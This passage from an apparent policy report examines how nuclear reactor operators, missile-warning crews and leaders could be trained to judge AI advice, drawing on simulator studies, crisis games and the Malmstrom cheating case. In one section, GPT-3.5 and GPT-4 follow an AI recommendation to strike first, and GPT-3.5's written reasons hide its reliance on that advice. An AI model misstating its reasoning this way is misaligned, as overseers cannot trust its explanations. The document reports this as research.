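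Halden's more recent experiments concern failures that automation conceals. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power in the automation itself, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as its designers intended, but on bad sensor data or in conditions they did not plan for. Two automatic systems may also work against each other, or automation may mask a broken component. For example, a controller that keeps a tank's level steady by pumping in more water can hide a leak. Similarly, missile-warning software that fills gaps in a failing sensor's data could hide the fault from the crew.

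The experiments test operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor to measure how systemic failures affect their performance and to find ways to help them. Skraaning's presentation describes the design but gives no results. IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden laboratories, listed a second experiment in the series on the programme for its May 2025 meeting (IFE, 2025).

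In a process-control experiment outside the nuclear industry, reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), participants worked through several trials with a decision aid that was always right. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Both failures made participants slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This suggests that a training exercise in which the instructor only switches the software off prepares a crew for the easier failure.

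Even well-drilled crews are less reliable in situations their procedures don't cover. Andersen (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra-procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, reanalysed simulator data from five crews of active, licensed operators and found signs of biased decision-making. Five crews are too few to estimate how common such bias is, and the data came from a study with a different purpose.

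### Idaho's survey on trusting an algorithm

Plants are introducing machine learning for maintenance before using it in the control room. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory built an application that diagnoses faults in a plant's cooling-water pumps. The application, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), displays the diagnosis, the model's confidence, recent sensor readings and a chart of the measurements that most influenced the result. The researchers showed a simplified version at a nuclear instrumentation conference and collected 32 responses.

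| Statement | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application shows enough information to trust its recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| The explanatory chart makes the recommendation more comfortable to accept | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| I would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| I would trust the algorithm over my own contrary conclusion | 9 | 16 | 7 |

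Walker and colleagues conclude in their summary that participants would likely be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, provided the application gave them enough information to trust it. They base this on a correlation of 0.60 between the answers to the first and third questions. But of the 27 people who thought the information sufficient, at least 16 did not say they would be comfortable deciding without understanding the algorithm.

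Walker and colleagues acknowledge the sample was small and probably did not include the maintenance staff who would use the application. The survey also measured attitudes rather than decisions, since no respondent had to accept or reject a wrong diagnosis. Respondents' familiarity with machine learning made little difference to their answers. One said they would thoroughly investigate their first disagreement with the algorithm and, if it proved right, accept its output more readily afterwards. That is a reasonable start, but a single success is weak evidence about a tool that fails once in a thousand uses.

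### Whether explanations improve judgement or only comfort

An explanation improves reliance only if it makes people more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. The Idaho survey could not test this, but a medical experiment suggests that explanations may not help much. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states by Jabbour and colleagues. Accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Biased advice with explanations still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant difference from biased advice alone.

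*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed experiments with military decision aids. The experiments tested a US military model for showing users an automated system's goals, reasoning and expectations. Showing more of this information sometimes improved performance and trust, but the results were inconsistent, and any gains in users' awareness of the situation were small. The displays also differed so much between experiments that it was hard to say what the researchers had tested.

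Telling people what a tool takes into account may be more useful than justifying each of its answers. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions between ships. Those who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. But following an aid more often helps when it is usually right, so this result alone does not show that participants became better at spotting its errors.

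Walker and colleagues offer another kind of information, a measure of how far the current data lie from anything in the training data. They used unusual readings to test several models that predicted a pump motor's temperature. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time. The ranges from a random forest, a common type of model, contained it only 43% of the time for the readings closest to the training data and 4% for the most distant. For another model, the figures were 18% and 0%. A third model's ranges nearly always contained the true temperature at large distances, but they were too wide to be useful.

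The models were therefore often most misleading where they had the least training data, and most of their ranges were not wide enough to reflect this. A missile-warning display could show a similar distance measure next to its confidence score, so that a crew could see when a track was unlike those in the training data and had reason to check it. Walker and colleagues did not test whether users act on such a warning, but they proposed an experiment comparing people's decisions with and without a model's recommendation.

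The same questions now arise for language models, which plant staff might ask about equipment or work orders. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI. Only five concerned operators' skill, and researchers had yet to study trust in language models in relation to the specific risks of nuclear plants. The team was running experiments on whether colour-coding a model's confidence changes users' behaviour, trust and eye movements, and planned to compare students with laboratory employees. Like Walker and colleagues, they aim partly to encourage adoption, and a display that makes users more comfortable may do that without making them better at catching mistakes.

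### What regulators ask for

US guidance already treats automation as a change to people's jobs. According to Stein's summary, the NRC's guide to reviewing human-factors programmes (NUREG-0711) calls for plants to justify which functions they automate, evaluate how people will monitor them, and show that operators can take over when the automation fails. NUREG-0700 covers displays, including how they present uncertainty. The NRC's AI plan for 2023–2027 adds workforce development. In 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for civil nuclear energy, published AI guidance that covers human factors and explainability and recommends stricter precautions for riskier uses.

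Inspectors need training too. NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that some plants were adopting data analysis to show that their maintenance was effective, so the NRC's resident inspectors had to understand the technology behind it.

Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, finds gaps in how this guidance applies to regulators' own use of AI. A tool that checks safety documents may be reliable for months, while its users gradually stop reading the documents and lose the skill to review them unaided. Testing the tool before introducing it would not reveal this. Stein proposes that reviewers form a first judgement on important questions before seeing the AI's output, do some reviews without AI, and occasionally take blind tests containing deliberate errors. Stein would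 also make knowledge of a tool's training data and likely failures part of staff qualifications. Stein does not report a trial of these proposals in a nuclear regulator. They would suit people who write intelligence assessments better than warning crews, who have only minutes.

In September 2026, the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff as part of a broad revision of its reactor rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Designers of small modular reactors often argue that more automation and built-in safety features will allow smaller crews, but *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish regulator SSM, points out that no reliable operating data yet support this.

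### What carries over to nuclear weapons

Failure drills are the easiest part of reactor operator training to copy. An instructor needs a realistic console, a recorded set of sensor data and permission to insert faults, which should include wrong labels as well as blank screens. A debriefing can then explain what each indicator measured, which the Three Mile Island crew did not know. Crews could also study one another's incidents, as reactor operators now do, if commands kept records of software faults and shared them with instructors.

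A personal licence could cover a particular tool and version, with a new test after any major update. The licence might also make officers feel more responsible for checking. Stein cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Complying with procedures alone did not give the same protection. The NRC is independent of the companies whose staff it examines. For similar independence, nuclear forces would need examiners with security clearances who did not report to the commander of the crew they were testing.

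A warning simulator would be less trustworthy than a reactor simulator. Engineers know how pressure falls when a valve sticks open, and they can check the simulator against data from real plants. They can model a missile's flight almost as well, but they have no data on how an adversary would begin a nuclear war or how every sensor would behave during one. The civil nuclear industry also has decades of experience operating hundreds of reactors. When reactor operators are in doubt, they can usually shut the reactor down and keep cooling it. A warning crew has no equally safe default, because reporting a false attack and dismissing a real one can both be catastrophic.

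Reactor training has also mostly assumed that instruments fail by accident, but researchers have begun to study deliberate deception. In a pilot simulator study at Idaho National Laboratory, two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience worked through ten scenarios over three days, including some in which displays were manipulated to show false readings. A 2025 American Nuclear Society conference programme lists a Halden simulator study of when crews would keep a plant running during a cyberattack. Exercises for warning crews could go further by having a separate team choose the false data and change its methods once the crew learns to recognise them.

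## Would training hold up in a nuclear crisis?

Most of the direct evidence on how people would use AI advice in a nuclear crisis comes from experiments and games. Their realism is uncertain because nobody can check them against a real nuclear war.

### A simulated launch decision

An undergraduate thesis comes closest to recreating Petrov's situation in 1983. In its experiment, 113 people each read five scenarios of a crisis with North Korea, with 25 warning indicators per scenario. One alarming indicator was a sudden near-silence in communications, which might mean that North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants had 105 seconds per scenario to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether the United States should launch a nuclear strike first.

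One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher controlled the assessments. The first four scenarios came in random order, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessments roughly matched the outcome every time for one of the AI groups, while the other group once saw an unreasonably high risk assessment for a calm scenario.

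In the fifth scenario, the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. The AI had supposedly used the same 25 indicators, so its estimate reflected a different reading of the evidence rather than new facts. The headcounts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 113.

| Group | Struck first in the fifth scenario | Number of people |
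|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had been right four times | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once in practice | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

People whose AI had always been right struck more than three times as often as people without an AI. A single AI failure during practice removed the difference. Participants' estimates of the risk followed the same pattern. These results agree with the Berlin experiments, which showed people a tool's failures, and extend the finding from leaking valves to a decision about nuclear use.

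The result is tentative because it depends on only 18 people who chose to strike. Participants were 27 years old on average, 68% said they had no significant relevant expertise, and 9% had a military affiliation. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so participants might have deferred to any confident adviser rather than to AI in particular. The AI's failure in practice was also a false warning in a calm scenario, the same situation participants faced minutes later, so it is unclear whether people who had seen the AI fail would also have dismissed a correct warning.

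A real crisis could weaken or strengthen deference to the AI. Officials might check more carefully when millions of lives are at stake, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and overload tend to increase reliance on automation, and an officer might have seen a tool work well for years rather than give four correct answers.

The researcher also ran the test on two now outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model struck in the fifth scenario. With advice from the AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 struck nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 cited the indicators as its reason and did not mention the advice. A second model that receives the first one's output is therefore a poor independent check, and its written reasons may not show that it relied on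 that output.

### Crisis games with AI

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, held for younger experts, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Groups worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had only conventional intelligence and diplomacy. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings about where bias might enter the group's reasoning, but the AI did not recommend any decision.

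Participants described trust in AI as highly selective. They took output that fitted their expectations as confirmation and tended to set aside the rest. Few groups could identify a moment when decision-makers would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Pogrebna and Paul report these discussions without counting decisions, so the workshop can't show how common the pattern was. It also can't show whether the bias warnings worked, because every group received them in its third attempt at the same crisis, and any improvement could have come from practice.

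The workshop's observations about groups matter more for training. Participants said that people rarely challenge doctrine in a crisis when a senior figure invokes it, and that it is socially difficult to reopen a provisional consensus. A major who has learned when the software fails must still interrupt a general to say so. Pogrebna and Paul point out that errors can also build up along the chain, since each stage inherits the biases of the stage before. The people deliberating may therefore start from a faulty detection even if they know their own tools well.

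In another game, held in December 2024, the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a Taiwan Strait crisis. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the AI council produced long lists covering nearly every angle, including evacuation plans and public messaging, while the human council concentrated on what it saw as the most pressing issues. A long list is useful to planners with a week to work, but with ten minutes left somebody has to shorten it, which takes the same judgement as before.

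In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), officials from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russia, which kept effective pressure on them throughout. Such an opponent might help instructors vary their exercises. *Human vs. Machine* compared 107 national security experts with language models that played a US-China crisis separately. At the workshop behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), more than 60 officials and experts discussed four imagined futures, including one in which AI errors had already caused nuclear near misses.

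None of these exercises tested how an AI adviser changes the decisions of trained leaders. To test that, researchers would have to assign teams at random to play with or without an adviser. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) calls for games of this kind that are simple enough to run dozens or hundreds of times, changing only the AI advice. Adding teams that had practised with a failing adviser would test the training too. Games between AI models, such as Payne's, are no substitute. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that such games produce data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict.

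### What the training room leaves out

Shanahan calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient" for understanding AI in nuclear command, because no simulation can capture the whole system during a real crisis. Some of what simulations leave out is especially important for learning when to trust a tool.

Participants in the launch simulation saw four outcomes in about seven minutes, but a warning officer can serve an entire career without seeing a nuclear attack. Officers find out whether ordinary tracks were missiles. With nuclear alarms, though, an officer who dismisses every one can be right as often as an officer who examines each carefully.

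Exercises can give crews the practice at recognising attacks that ordinary duty doesn't, but only if simulated attacks are far more common than real ones. If half of the alarms in an exercise are attacks, crews practise with odds that are far too high for ordinary days. An instructor can explain that the exercise doesn't reflect how often attacks happen, but it is uncertain whether a crew under stress could apply what it learned about recognising attacks without overestimating their likelihood.

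Fear is harder to reproduce in training than time pressure. Crews usually know when they are in an exercise, so they expect something to happen and know that nobody will die. The most realistic test would be an unannounced simulated attack on a live display. NORAD's crews experienced that in 1979, and the Pentagon's rules on advance notice are meant to prevent a repeat.

The tools also change. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a January 2026 Pentagon memo that calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Certified warning systems presumably change much more slowly, but an intelligence analyst whose reports reach a nuclear conference could be using a different model, with different errors, every few months.

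It is also unclear who could write the lessons, because a course on a particular tool's failures requires knowledge of both the tool and nuclear operations. At the February 2026 roundtable in Washington behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), more than 60 specialists observed that policymakers often do not know the models' limits in enough detail, while developers often do not know nuclear operations well enough to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis.

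### What 300 perfect drills can show

Suppose a crew gets through 300 drills without a serious error. If its true chance of error in any one drill is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is:

(1 − *p*)^300

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.01. A crew that fails in 1% of drills would therefore have a perfect record about one time in 20. The record rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of perfect drills.

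| Drills without an error | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 58 years |

Crews could pool their results to reach 3,000 drills sooner, but the average could hide a weak crew. The forces would also need separate counts for false alarms and real attacks, since a crew can be good at one and bad at the other. If a new software version arrives every 30 days and evidence from the old one doesn't carry over, a crew doing weekly drills completes about four on each version, which is too few to rule out a 50% failure rate even if all four are perfect.

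The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble the real event. No number of drills would show how crews handle a failure that instructors never thought of.

A failure rate of 1% could be tolerable if other people caught the errors. Three independent checks that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million cases, but if they share the same software, they could all fail together close to 1% of the time. Drills for one crew at a time can't reveal these shared failures, so the forces also need exercises in which a single fault reaches every level at once.

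Drills are much better at exposing poor training than at proving that training is good. If a crew accepts wrong labels in six of its first 30 drills, instructors know within months that something needs fixing. But even 300 drills without an error can't rule out a failure rate of up to 1.0%, and a single error raises that limit only to about 1.6%. A perfect score is therefore only slightly better evidence than a score with one mistake, and a poor basis for promoting one officer over another.

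### Perfect scores in the missile force

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that officers who operate nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency exams. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) recounts that investigators had found the test material on airmen's phones during a drug inquiry. At a briefing that March, the Defense Department (2014) said that the cheating investigation had grown to 100 officers, nine of whom had been cleared. The base had roughly 200 missile officers. Some of those implicated had sent or received answers, and others had known about the cheating and not reported it. It may have begun as early as November 2011.

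The pass mark was 90%. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They wanted 100%, because some commanders decided promotions on the scores alone. Each officer took three exams a month, each with about 30 questions. An officer with a 98% chance of getting each question right would score 100% on all three exams in only about one month in six.

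A retest supports Wilson's claim that the officers knew the material. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 missile officers, nearly the whole force, retook the exam and 95.6% passed, in line with past averages. Because the earlier pass rates were similar, they had not revealed the cheating. According to PBS's *Cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional 2013*, a report rated the force "thoroughly professional" while the cheating was under way.

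The Air Force's investigator, Lieutenant General James Holmes, blamed senior leaders for demanding a "zero defect" culture that was "unrealistic and unobtainable". He concluded that this demand had worsened morale and encouraged dishonesty, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. The Center also reports that the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, had recently told crews at another missile base that there was "no room for error, none". Crews had reason to take such statements literally, because the Air Force had earlier taken 17 launch officers at a base in North Dakota off duty after they received a poor but passing grade (Air Force Magazine, 2014).

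Commanders also sent a conflicting message. The investigation found no commander who had taken part in the cheating or known of its specific forms. But 60.2% of respondents to its survey agreed at least partly that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The investigators also found evidence that instructors at the training school had led students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases. The Navy also said in February 2014 that about 30 people at one of its reactor schools had allegedly cheated on a qualification exam, Air Force Magazine reports.

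Wilson said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying and working on their weaknesses. Even simulator sessions, originally meant for practice, had become evaluations. This seriously hinders the best-supported kind of training, in which people learn how a tool fails by first being fooled by it. A crew that could lose a promotion by being fooled has a strong reason to ask the previous crew which fault the instructor planted. Crews would then get excellent results without learning anything.

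The Malmstrom exams tested whether launch crews knew their procedures. Demanding near-perfect performance makes some sense for fixed steps but much less for interpreting ambiguous data, where an officer can reason well and still be wrong. An instructor could instead grade what the officer checked and whether the officer's confidence matched the evidence.

After the scandal, Wilson replaced exam scores with pass or fail and promised more observation of crews at work, modeled on aircrew testing. He also wanted crew commanders to stop phoning superiors for permission to make decisions that a captain or lieutenant should be able to make. The same independence would help a warning officer who doubted a display.

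### What training cannot fix

Even a well-trained officer may be ordered to trust the tool, much as the Army taught Patriot crews to do. Military leaders can create similar pressure without a formal order. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told staff that "speed wins" and called for eliminating naysayers. He was apparently talking about officials who obstruct AI projects, but a lieutenant who has just questioned a new tool could easily feel targeted too.

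Officers also can't question AI that they don't know about. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that experts worry most that it is getting harder to keep nuclear decisions separate from conventional ones. Training could teach the people at a nuclear conference to ask how a report was produced, but they would get no useful answer if nobody had recorded this.

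Some outputs are impossible to judge even when everyone knows where they came from. *AI In The Line Of Fire* opens with a fictional president whose AI adviser recommends a demonstration strike with a small nuclear weapon, giving a 73.7% chance that it will deter the enemy and a 14.2% risk of escalation. The article calls for training in "AI scepticism", with exercises in which commanders challenge such advice. But no one has a record of nuclear demonstration strikes to check the 14.2% against. A sceptical president would have good reason to ignore the figure but no way to find a better one. The article says such training requires transparent systems, so it doesn't offer scepticism as a remedy for opaque ones.

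Finally, operators may have too little time to use their training. Rautenbach cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli AI system that generated lists of people to target in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts remain largely unverified, said that human checks sometimes took as little as 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. If that is accurate, teaching those officers more about classification errors would have changed little, because the procedure gave them no time to look for errors. After a nuclear warning, a crew may have only a few minutes, which is enough for one or two checks chosen in advance but not for an inquiry. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that slow human communication can itself calm a crisis. Lengthening decision time, as some have proposed, would also give crews more chance to use their training.

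### Inevitable accidents and the submarine exception

The sociologist Charles Perrow described similar obstacles in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Such systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, so small failures combine into something their operators don't understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding a safety device can make matters worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

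Nuclear warning has both properties, at least when leaders plan to launch on warning. In 1979, a test scenario appeared on live displays, and nobody could later explain how. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that organisations often hide their errors or fail to learn from them, which fits the Malmstrom officers' silence.

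The theory is hard to test because it doesn't specify how soon an "inevitable" accident should happen. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no accidental nuclear war in those 77 years. If the risk were the same every year, the drill calculation would rule out only an annual risk above about 4%, so the record is compatible with both a dangerous system and a very safe one.

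SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, is the usual counterexample. In April 1963, USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought that a pipe had probably failed and let in water, that the reactor had then shut down, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Perrow later described this kind of chain of failures. The Navy created SUBSAFE within months. It had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat from 1915 to 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification.

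Some of the improvement must come from better submarines, since many of the earlier losses were primitive or wartime boats. Still, no certified submarine has been lost at sea in more than 60 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good organisation can't prevent accidents in complex, dangerous systems.

SUBSAFE works partly because it covers so little. It aims only to keep the sea out of the hull and to ensure that a flooding submarine can surface. For the parts that matter to those two goals, the Navy requires documented proof that the design, materials, workmanship and tests were right. People who do not answer to the project's manager can refuse certification, and auditors check the records. Staff also receive regular training, which includes the story of the *Thresher*, but the Navy does not rely on sailors' vigilance to make up for an uninspected pipe joint.

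Nuclear forces could apply the same method to narrow, testable requirements. They could demand proof that test data can't reach a live display, that a failed sensor never looks like a working one that has detected nothing, that every report records any AI used to produce it, and that nobody can change a tool without retesting it and retraining its users. Meeting each requirement would also leave operators with one less thing to remember in a crisis.

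The comparison with submarine safety fails when officers must decide whether an attack is real. The Navy can test a pipe joint at the pressure it will face and certify the weld, but no inspector could certify an officer's judgement of an adversary's intentions in the same way. Submarines also dive often enough to reveal many defects before they kill anyone. The inspections guard against the sea, whereas an adversary would study the rules and look for a way around them. A submarine crew in trouble can surface, but a warning crew has no such safe default.

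## What rules exist, and what policy steps have been proposed?

The Pentagon already requires people who operate autonomous weapons to be trained in the systems' limits. That rule does not seem to cover the people who assess missile warnings. Most laws and international statements on AI and nuclear weapons address whether a person makes the decision, without specifying what that person should know. Some proposals would teach operators when to doubt their tools, and others would reduce the harm when operators make mistakes.

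### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under it, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must train both groups in what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. They must also review that training periodically and certify that operators have completed it. Controls must make sense to a trained operator, and the services must retest a system after changing it.

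The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this kind of training. But the directive governs weapons, so it seems not to cover software that only sorts missile tracks or drafts options for a president. The directive also doesn't specify what form the training must take, so a service could apparently comply with a lecture on a system's limits, although in experiments people learned more from seeing a tool fail than from hearing that it could.

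The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls on states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge each situation and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". That would include an intelligence analyst who uses a chatbot and the officer who approves its use. The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and it isn't legally binding. An early version from February 2023 also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States left that sentence out of the final version in November.

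Congress dealt with nuclear weapons directly in the defence act for 2025. As the Federation of American Scientists' memo notes, section 1638 says that any use of AI should preserve the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". These are things a person has to do, such as turning a key, so that no weapon launches by default. The principle protects only the last step, after the president has decided. It would still be met if an AI tool produced a false assessment, the president believed it and two officers turned their keys.

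The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy, went further. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and "informing" would include the work of warning crews and briefers. But a later administration can change the policy without asking Congress, and neither the promise nor section 1638 requires any training.

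### AI education that already exists

STRATCOM now describes AI as part of its ordinary work, which makes training more urgent. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He linked this to a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce and said the tools help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The quoted passage doesn't identify the data, so it doesn't show that warning crews use machine-learning software.

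The Pentagon's general plan for AI education, from 2020, sorts personnel into six groups, according to whether they lead AI work, drive it, create AI, embed it, facilitate its use or employ it. Most nuclear operators would be in the last group, the end users. Courses combine online classes, small live sessions and a final project on the job. The plan is older than ChatGPT, so it could not have been designed with today's language models in mind.

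Other programmes teach people before they take up nuclear work, or teach those who advise on it. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and Stanford University runs an AI boot camp for congressional staff. The Institute for Security and Technology has started an accelerator, a short programme to give mid-career national security professionals hands-on technical knowledge of AI. Its first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy concludes from that week that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to learn more about each other's fields. The programme could help officials ask better questions before they buy a tool, but it would be less useful to an officer who needs to know what a particular display looks like when a sensor fails.

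Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, has been fairly open about educating its forces on AI. In its first basic policy on AI, published in July 2024, the Ministry of Defense expects AI to help commanders make decisions, warns of errors and bias, and insists on human involvement. The air force has listed "literacy education" among its needs, and researchers at the navy's staff college want more personnel who know AI analysis well. These documents contain little about the political leaders who would decide whether to use force.

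None of these programmes, according to their organisers' public descriptions, teaches missile-warning crews how the software on their own consoles can fail. Such courses may well exist, but the armed forces would keep them secret because instructors would have to discuss a system's weaknesses. The lack of a public course is therefore weak evidence that crews go untrained, though it prevents outsiders from comparing what crews learn with what experiments suggest they should. The Pentagon could publish how many hours a course lasts, how often crews practise with a failing tool and who examines them, without revealing any system's error rate.

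### Training operators to doubt

In a 2022 article written as a research fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, Rautenbach hoped for a healthy scepticism among operators. A longer report from that year's fellowship makes the case for training in more detail. It is written for philanthropists who might fund work on nuclear risk, so it rates possible measures by how much they would help and how likely they are to happen.

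The report's case for training starts from the claim that human uncertainty helped to prevent nuclear war in past crises, because officers who received apparently reliable warnings held back when they were not convinced. AI could weaken that restraint in two ways. An officer might accept a false warning because the tool seems better than any person. Even when no alarm has sounded, a commander who believes that AI has supplied nearly perfect information might take a risk that he would otherwise have avoided.

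Training should therefore keep operators moderately skeptical of algorithms. The fellowship report recommends teaching everyone in the decision process, including support staff, what a tool does, what its inherent flaws are, and how people tend to behave when they work with machines. Courses should cover benefits as well as risks, because officers who learn only about failures could become unwilling to use a good tool. The report also argues that the more a machine does by itself, the more training its users need, a conclusion Hawley drew from his work on Patriot.

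This training centres on the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions beyond which its designers did not intend it to work. A user who knows these boundaries can avoid using the tool outside them, or can do so and knowingly accept the risk. A warning crew often can't keep the tool within its boundaries, because an adversary chooses what to launch and when, but the crew can give the tool less weight and rely more on other evidence.

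The report rates six measures. Its ratings are judgements, and the table puts them in brief.

| Measure | Likely effect | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of NC3 altogether | High | Not realistic |
| Improve AI until its flaws disappear | High | Unlikely to succeed |
| Change nuclear policy to allow more time | Could nearly remove the risk | Very low in 2022 |
| Train operators in the tools' limits | Low to medium | High |
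| Build confidence between states | Varies by measure | Varies with relations |
| Keep a human in the loop | Useful, but not enough alone | Difficult at machine speed |

Training is rated low to medium for effect because the results depend heavily on where and how it takes place, and because people will still make errors afterwards. It is highly feasible because armed forces already want well-trained operators. Changing nuclear policy would help a great deal but is less feasible, having faced strong resistance after Russia invaded Ukraine.

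A funder could roughly compare training with ending launch on warning by multiplying how much each would cut the risk of a mistaken launch by its chance of adoption. To use invented figures, if good training would cut the risk by 10% and governments were 90% likely to provide it, the expected reduction would be 9%. If ending launch on warning would cut the risk by 80%, it would need a chance of adoption above about 11% to be the better investment, though a government could do both.

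The rating for training seems about right, since training has reduced some errors in experiments without eliminating them. The proposal's goal is weaker. The fellowship report relies heavily on Petrov, whose contribution may have been smaller than the usual story suggests, and it does not describe a course or a way to tell reasonable doubt from excessive doubt.

An instructor could measure doubt by asking officers how likely each of a tool's labels is to be right. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, then compares their answers with the truth:

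Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose a tool labels ten tracks as missiles, and eight of those labels are right.

| Officer | Stated probability that the label is right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every label | 100% for all ten | 0.20 |
| Doubts every label equally | 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
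| Knows the tool's average accuracy | 80% for all ten | 0.16 |
| Knows when the tool tends to fail | 95% for the eight right labels, 20% for the two wrong ones | 0.01 |

An officer who doubts every output does worse than one who trusts every output. Knowing the tool's average accuracy helps a little, but knowing when it fails helps far more, so a course should teach officers which outputs to doubt. The score treats a missed launch and a false track as equally bad, so instructors would need to report the two separately.

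### Training leaders and their analysts

Warning crews need to know a tool's limits, and scholars who study decisions to go to war have proposed similar education for political leaders and the intelligence analysts who support them. They note that research on AI education covers journalists, doctors, librarians and construction workers, but rarely leaders or analysts. Leaders have little time for courses and may not realize what they don't know.

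The scholars would teach analysts three measures of a model's performance. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right, precision is the share of its alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real events for which it gives an alert. The Space Force team estimated that there are 1,200 false tracks for every missile. At that ratio, a program that never reported a missile would have an accuracy of 99.9% and a recall of zero. A leader who asked only about accuracy could mistake this useless tool for a good one.

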